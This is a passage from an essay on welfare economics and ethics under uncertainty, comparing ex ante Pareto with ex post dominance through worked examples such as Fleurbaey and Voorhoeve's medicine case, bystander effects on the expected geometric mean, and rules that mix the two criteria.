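Fleurbaey imagines that climate change will either benefit the high latitudes and harm the low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than without climate change. But nobody's expected utility falls, because everybody has a chance of gaining. A rule based only on expected utilities therefore rates climate change as harmless, although it would rate either result as a catastrophe. Similarly, both results of the Opposed gamble have a lower product than Sure, yet each principal has an expected utility of 5 from the gamble instead of 4.

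Fleurbaey defends statewise dominance by imagining an adviser who shares the decision-maker's view of final results and knows which state will occur. If this adviser would recommend the same option in every state, the decision-maker can work out the advice without hearing it, and should follow it.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) develop the argument with a medical case in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* Two ten-year-old children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives both of them the same medicine, chosen from two. The first leaves both with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second leaves one child with excellent vision (utility 1) and the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65), and each child is equally likely to get either outcome. Each child's expected utility from the second medicine is 0.825, so a guardian acting for one child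 and knowing only the odds would choose it.

Teresa cares about equality as well as total well-being, and if she knew which child would lose, she would choose the first medicine. Even without knowing, she can infer that one guardian, if fully informed, would oppose the second medicine, and that she would agree, whichever guardian that is. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine. Their principle is that someone who would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state should rank them that way before knowing the state.

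Whether the product rule ranks the final results as Teresa does depends on the zero point. If the zero point is a utility of 0, the equal result has a product of 0.64 and the unequal one 0.65. The equal result has the higher product if the zero point is above 0.2. A natural choice of zero point is the utility of blindness, which is what happens if Teresa does nothing. The severe impairment is only slightly better than blindness, so the utility of blindness is probably well above 0.2. If it were 0.6, the products would be 0.04 for the equal result and 0.02 for the unequal one.

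The case simplifies the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision about routine mammograms for women in their forties. The Task Force judged that the expected harms of screening modestly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman, and recommended against it. Screening would have considerably helped the women who had undiagnosed cancer and would otherwise be among the worst off.

Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, prove that every continuous, equity-regarding welfare function, applied state by state, must sometimes reject an option that everyone prefers. A welfare function is equity-regarding if it favours transfers that narrow the gap between two people without changing the total, as the product does for positive gains. Their proof compares a lottery over all rearrangements of an unequal distribution, such as the Opposed gamble, with a sure amount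 slightly below what each person expects from the lottery.

Adler and Sanchirico accept this consequence. They argue that each individual in the comparison considers only their own well-being, while the decision-maker also cares about how well-being is distributed. They expect these perspectives to conflict, and see no reason in that for the decision-maker to stop caring about distribution. They also consider the objection that people will try to overturn a choice they all dislike. They reply that any harm from such resistance is a result of the choice, so an ex post decision-maker already takes it into account.

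### What defenders of ex ante Pareto can reply

The title of an online essay, *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests*, states the main attraction of the opposing view. Ex ante prioritarianism gives extra weight to people whose expected well-being is low. The product of expectations has this form because it ranks options by the sum of the logarithms of expected gains. It favours people with poor prospects without rejecting a gamble that everybody wants.

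Teresa's position also differs from that of someone who acts for principals. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve deliberately make her a stranger who owns the medicine, and set aside the complication that officials and doctors may be agents of the people they affect. They argue that even if Adam and Bill were adults who asked for the second medicine, giving them the first might not violate their autonomy, because deferring to a poorly informed preference may not promote autonomy, and because autonomy requires deference only on choices that a person has a right to make.

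The first reason would justify overriding many ordinary decisions, because anyone who takes a risk lacks information about the result. The second reason depends on who owns the medicine. If Adam and Bill had bought it and hired Teresa to administer it, the choice would be theirs. The case for overriding a unanimous preference is therefore weaker when the decision-maker manages the principals' own resources on their instructions than when a public body distributes its own.

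A contractarian defence of following unanimous preferences appeals to what the affected people would agree to. If each cares only about their own well-being, they would all agree to an option that raises everyone's expected utility. Adler and Sanchirico reply that the leading contractarians don't support this version of the argument. John Rawls is concerned with the distribution of goods such as income, not well-being, and T. M. Scanlon stresses that the parties to an agreement may have aims other than self-interest. Both also use a hypothetical agreement once, to select general rules, not for each decision. This is compatible with a decision-maker who chooses a complete policy once, by maximising the product of expected utilities, and then keeps to it.

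Adler and Sanchirico show how much utility a planner can waste by not keeping to the result of a coin toss. In their example, a toss decides which of two people gets 100 units of utility, and each further toss uses up one unit. The product of the two people's expected utilities is zero if the planner accepts a result, and positive if the planner tosses again and something will be left to win. The planner therefore keeps tossing until one unit remains. A planner who foresees this still tosses again, because even a half chance of a single unit for each person has a larger product than (100,0). Under Epstein and Segal's updated rule, which counts the chances people had earlier, the planner accepts the first result because it scores 10,000, against about 7,400 for tossing again.

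A defender can also question whether the final gains fully describe the results. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve distinguish two views of why lotteries are fair. On the first, a lottery merely guards against favouritism, so an impartial Teresa has no reason to value it. On the second, an unequal result is less unfair if the loser had an equal chance of winning. Teresa must then compare two outcomes. In one, both children are considerably impaired and never had a chance of anything better. In the other, one child is sighted and one is severely impaired, but each had an even chance of full sight. She might reasonably prefer either. If she prefers the unequal outcome, statewise dominance and ex ante Pareto agree. The climate example therefore refutes ex ante Pareto only if having had a chance does little to make up for losing.

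Another reply makes the principle more precise. Ex ante Pareto refers to what each person expects, but this depends on how we pick the person out. The first principal expects 5 from the Opposed gamble, while "whoever loses the toss" is certain to get 1. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* considers two ways to complete the definition. On the "subvaluationist" reading, an option need only be better for everyone under one way of picking people out, which turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. For example, if a coin decides which principal we call A and which B, both A and B expect 5 from a guaranteed (9,1), which therefore beats (4,4). The paper favours the "supervaluationist" reading, which requires the option to be better for everyone under every way of picking people out. The Opposed gamble then isn't better for everyone than Sure, because the loser gets 1 instead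 of 4.

### Which choices prevent an inequality

The ex post argument applies only when the decision-maker would make the same choice in every state. The table compares the products of the principals' utilities in each state for the three cases in which an ex post rule overrides a preference both principals share.

| Choice | Rules that make it | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure over the Opposed gamble | All three ex post rules | Sure is better, 16 to 9 | Sure is better, 16 to 9 |
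| Losing gamble over Sure | Expected product | Sure is better, 16 to 0 | Gamble is better, 49 to 16 |
| Sure over the Shared gamble | Expected log product | Sure is better, 16 to 1 | Gamble is better, 81 to 16 |

Full information settles the matter only in the first row, which is also the only row where the choice prevents an inequality. In the other two rows, the principals are equal in every state of both options, so a fully informed adviser would side with both or against both. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument doesn't challenge ex ante Pareto when everyone's results are perfectly correlated. The supervaluationist reading also upholds the principle in these two rows, because every way of picking out the principals gives the same expected gains.

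Adler and Sanchirico are more tolerant of the result in the third row. They suggest that a prioritarian might regard choosing Sure as justified paternalism, on the grounds that morality requires more caution than the principals show. This would not justify the result in the second row, where maximising the expected product is less cautious than the principals are, or the long shots that the rule favours when many principals have identical interests.

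Even a choice that prevents an inequality can be a bad one. The expected geometric mean prefers a sure 0.01 for each of two people to a coin toss that gives one of them 100 and the other nothing. Dominance supports this preference only if (0.01,0.01) is better than (100,0). The product ranks it higher because any positive number exceeds zero, but Teresa would not have to agree. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't assume that every improvement for the worst off outweighs every loss in total utility. In such a case, the fault is in how the product ranks sure outcomes, and uncertainty only makes it visible.

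The full-information principle also stops applying after a small change to the Opposed gamble. Suppose the gamble now gives both principals 5 with a probability of 1 per cent, and is otherwise unchanged. It is then better than Sure in one unlikely state, so the principle no longer requires Sure. Most people who would choose Sure before the change would presumably still choose it. To justify that choice, they need a way to weigh the states against each other.

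### A rule that respects shared risks

Fleurbaey derives one from three conditions:

- Dominance: if an option's result is better in every state, rank it higher.
- Pareto for equal risk: if two options both leave everyone equal in every state, rank higher the one from which everyone expects more.
- Pareto without risk: if two outcomes are certain, rank higher the one that gives everyone more.

The third condition ensures that each distribution has an equally distributed equivalent, which for (9,1) under the product rule is 3 each. Replacing the result in each state with its equivalent gives a new option that, by dominance, is as good as the original. Everyone is now equal in every state, so the second condition ranks options by the average of the equivalents. The Opposed gamble becomes a sure 3 each, which ranks below Sure. The modified version is worth 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.02 and also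 ranks below Sure.

The theorem doesn't determine how to rank outcomes that are certain. But a decision-maker who ranks them by the product and accepts the three conditions must rank options by the expected geometric mean. Ranking options by the expected product or the expected log product satisfies dominance but fails the condition on equal risks.

The theorem affects how risks should be spread. Suppose an accident would reduce a person's gain from 9 to 1, and each of two people has a one-half chance of suffering it. The expected geometric mean is 3 if the accident is certain to hit exactly one of them, 4 if their risks are independent, and 5 if it hits both or neither. Fleurbaey obtains the same order for fatal hazards with equal expected numbers of deaths. He considers it intuitive that a hazard certain to kill somebody is the worst. It is less intuitive that a hazard that kills everyone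 or no one is the best. He suspects that people who disagree are thinking of the danger to later generations, who should be included in the population from the start.

The conditions also restrict how the decision-maker measures final results. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, prove that a difficulty arises, even without considering inequality, if riskless outcomes are judged without regard to people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a cautious person values money by its square root and another values it linearly. The cautious person is indifferent between a sure 4 and even odds of 1 or 9. If equal amounts of money always make the two equally well off, they are equally well off in each state of the gamble, so by dominance the gamble is as good for one as for the other. A sure 4 is also equally good for both. The second person should therefore be indifferent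 between the gamble and a sure 4, but values the gamble at 5. A decision-maker who wants to respect both preferences and dominance must therefore let attitudes to risk affect how well off people count as being, as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities do.

### When bystanders change the choice

The expected geometric mean has its own drawback, which is that its ranking of two options can depend on how many bystanders are counted, even if their gains are the same under both. If we add bystanders who gain 1 in every state to both Sure and the Shared gamble, making n principals in all, Sure scores the n-th root of 16 and the gamble scores the average of 1 and the n-th root of 81.

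| Principals in all | Sure | Shared gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | Gamble |
| 3 | 2.520 | 2.663 | Gamble |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 5 | 1.741 | 1.704 | Sure |
| 10 | 1.320 | 1.276 | Sure |

The two affected principals prefer the gamble however many bystanders there are, and the bystanders are indifferent, but adding a third bystander makes the rule reject the gamble. For large n, the n-th root of a product N is approximately 1 + (log N)/n, so as the number of bystanders grows, the rule approaches maximising the expected log product, which is more cautious than the affected principals want.

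The number of bystanders matters, but the size of their gains does not, as long as each gain is more than zero. If each bystander gained 100 instead of 1, both scores would rise by the same factor. Under other rules of the same kind, the size of the gains can matter too. For example, a rule could score each option by averaging the smallest gain in each state. With only the two affected principals, the Shared gamble then beats Sure by 5 to 4. With a bystander who always gains 5, the smallest gains in the gamble are 1 and 5, which average 3, so Sure wins by 4 to 3.

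Fleurbaey notes that, in practice, the dead are the only people a decision can't affect at all. If the decision-maker includes them, their number influences which risks the living may take. If the decision-maker leaves them out, the verdict on the same plan can change as people die. He expects few serious inconsistencies, because most decisions affect people who are alive now. He also thinks that past generations have some relevance, since there is something ominous about a risk that could leave people worse off than their ancestors. But this defence doesn't fit the geometric mean, because if the bystanders in the example gained only 0.1, a third bystander would still reverse the choice even though the affected principals would be better off than the bystanders in every state.

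Counting only the principals whom a choice affects also fails. An example adapted from Fleurbaey has three options for Ann and Bob, two of which are gambles with even odds.

| Option | First state | Second state | Expected gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | (2,2) | (2,2) | (2,2) |
| Ann's gamble | (4.1,2) | (0.1,2) | (2.1,2) |
| Joint gamble | (2.9,2.9) | (0.9,0.9) | (1.9,1.9) |

Only Ann is affected by the choice between the status quo and her gamble, and she prefers the gamble. Both principals prefer the status quo to the joint gamble. Ann's gamble should therefore rank above the joint gamble. But the joint gamble has the larger product in both states (8.41 against 8.2, and 0.81 against 0.2), so dominance requires the opposite ranking. Fleurbaey proves that any rule that satisfies dominance and respects a group's shared preference about an equal risk that affects nobody else must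 rank options by a weighted sum of expected utilities. This strengthens Harsanyi's theorem because it requires much less agreement between the rule and the principals.

Rules that weight people by their rank, such as the one with weights of one quarter and three quarters, are a partial remedy. Fleurbaey shows that they respect unanimous preferences whenever risk leaves the order of the principals unchanged. In the first bystander example, they choose the Shared gamble regardless of the number of bystanders, because no bystander ever gains more than an affected principal. But the decision-maker must be able to tell who is better off than whom, which requires the comparison of units that the product avoids.

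### Removing the options that everyone disfavours

A simpler repair keeps the expected product but first excludes some options. Kowalczyk states ex ante Pareto as a rule for choice, on which one should not take an option if another available option has a better prospect for everyone affected. The decision-maker could remove all options that break this rule and then maximise the expected product among the rest. They would then never choose the Losing gamble when Sure is available.

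Add a third option that gives (10,2) for certain, and compare the options in pairs:

- Sure beats the Losing gamble, because both principals expect 4 from it instead of 3.5.
- The Losing gamble beats (10,2), by 24.5 to 20. The filter removes neither, since the first principal prefers (10,2) and the second prefers the gamble.
- (10,2) beats Sure, by 20 to 16. The filter again removes neither.

The choices form a cycle. A decision-maker who started with any of the three options could pay a small fee to exchange it for the one that beats it, and after three exchanges would have the original option and less money. When all three are available, the filter removes the Losing gamble and the rule chooses (10,2). If Sure is then withdrawn, the rule switches to the Losing gamble, even though it had not chosen Sure.

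The expected geometric mean has the same problem when combined with the filter. The Opposed gamble beats Sure by unanimity, Sure beats a guaranteed (12,1) by 4 to 3.46, and (12,1) beats the Opposed gamble by 3.46 to 3. The filter reverses the order of two options, and a third option whose score lies between theirs can complete a cycle if the filter doesn't apply when it is compared with either of them.

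A single dissenter is also enough to disable the filter. Suppose that ten principals can have either a sure gain of 1 each or a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of giving nine of them 1.6 and the tenth 101, and nothing for anyone otherwise. The tenth expects 1.01 from the gamble, slightly more than the sure 1, so the filter does not exclude the gamble. Its expected product is about 69, against 1 for the sure option, so the rule selects it, and the other nine principals' expected gains fall from 1 to 0.016. A filter can prevent a choice that everybody disfavours, but it does not remove the rule's tendency to favour shared risk, which led to that choice.

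### Averaging the two kinds of rule

In 1997, Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed combining an ex ante criterion with an ex post one. For the Nash product, a decision-maker could average the geometric mean of the expected gains and the expected geometric mean, with equal weights. The appeal is clearest for an indivisible prize worth 1 to either of two people. Awarding it outright scores 0, tossing a coin for it scores 0.25, and giving each person a sure 0.5 scores 0.5. The mixture therefore ranks a fair chance above none and an equal result above a fair chance. The product of expected gains alone would score the toss and the equal result the same, and the expected geometric mean alone would score the toss and the outright award the same.

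Fleurbaey objects that such a mixture combines the drawbacks of its two parts. The Opposed gamble scores 5 on the first part and 3 on the second, for an average of 4. The mixture therefore ranks a sure 4.5 for each principal above the gamble, which violates ex ante Pareto because both principals expect 5 from the gamble. It also ranks the gamble above a sure 3.5 for each, which violates dominance because the sure option has the larger product in both states (12.25 against 9). Changing the weights moves the gamble's score between 3 and 5, but any mixture that gives some weight to both parts violates both principles.

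Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, make the same criticism and add that these mixtures generally don't allow separate evaluation of states or of groups of people. They try instead to give weight to chances by letting the value of a person's final situation depend on what could have happened to that person in other states, so a loser who had a fair chance may count as better off than one who had none. When dominance is applied to these fuller descriptions, a preference for the coin toss no longer violates it. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) continue this work in *Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment*.

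The richer descriptions answer Diamond's objection, but Fleurbaey and colleagues find that the main conflict remains. A decision-maker who wants to prioritise the worst off must still violate dominance, override some shared preferences, or let unaffected people influence the choice.
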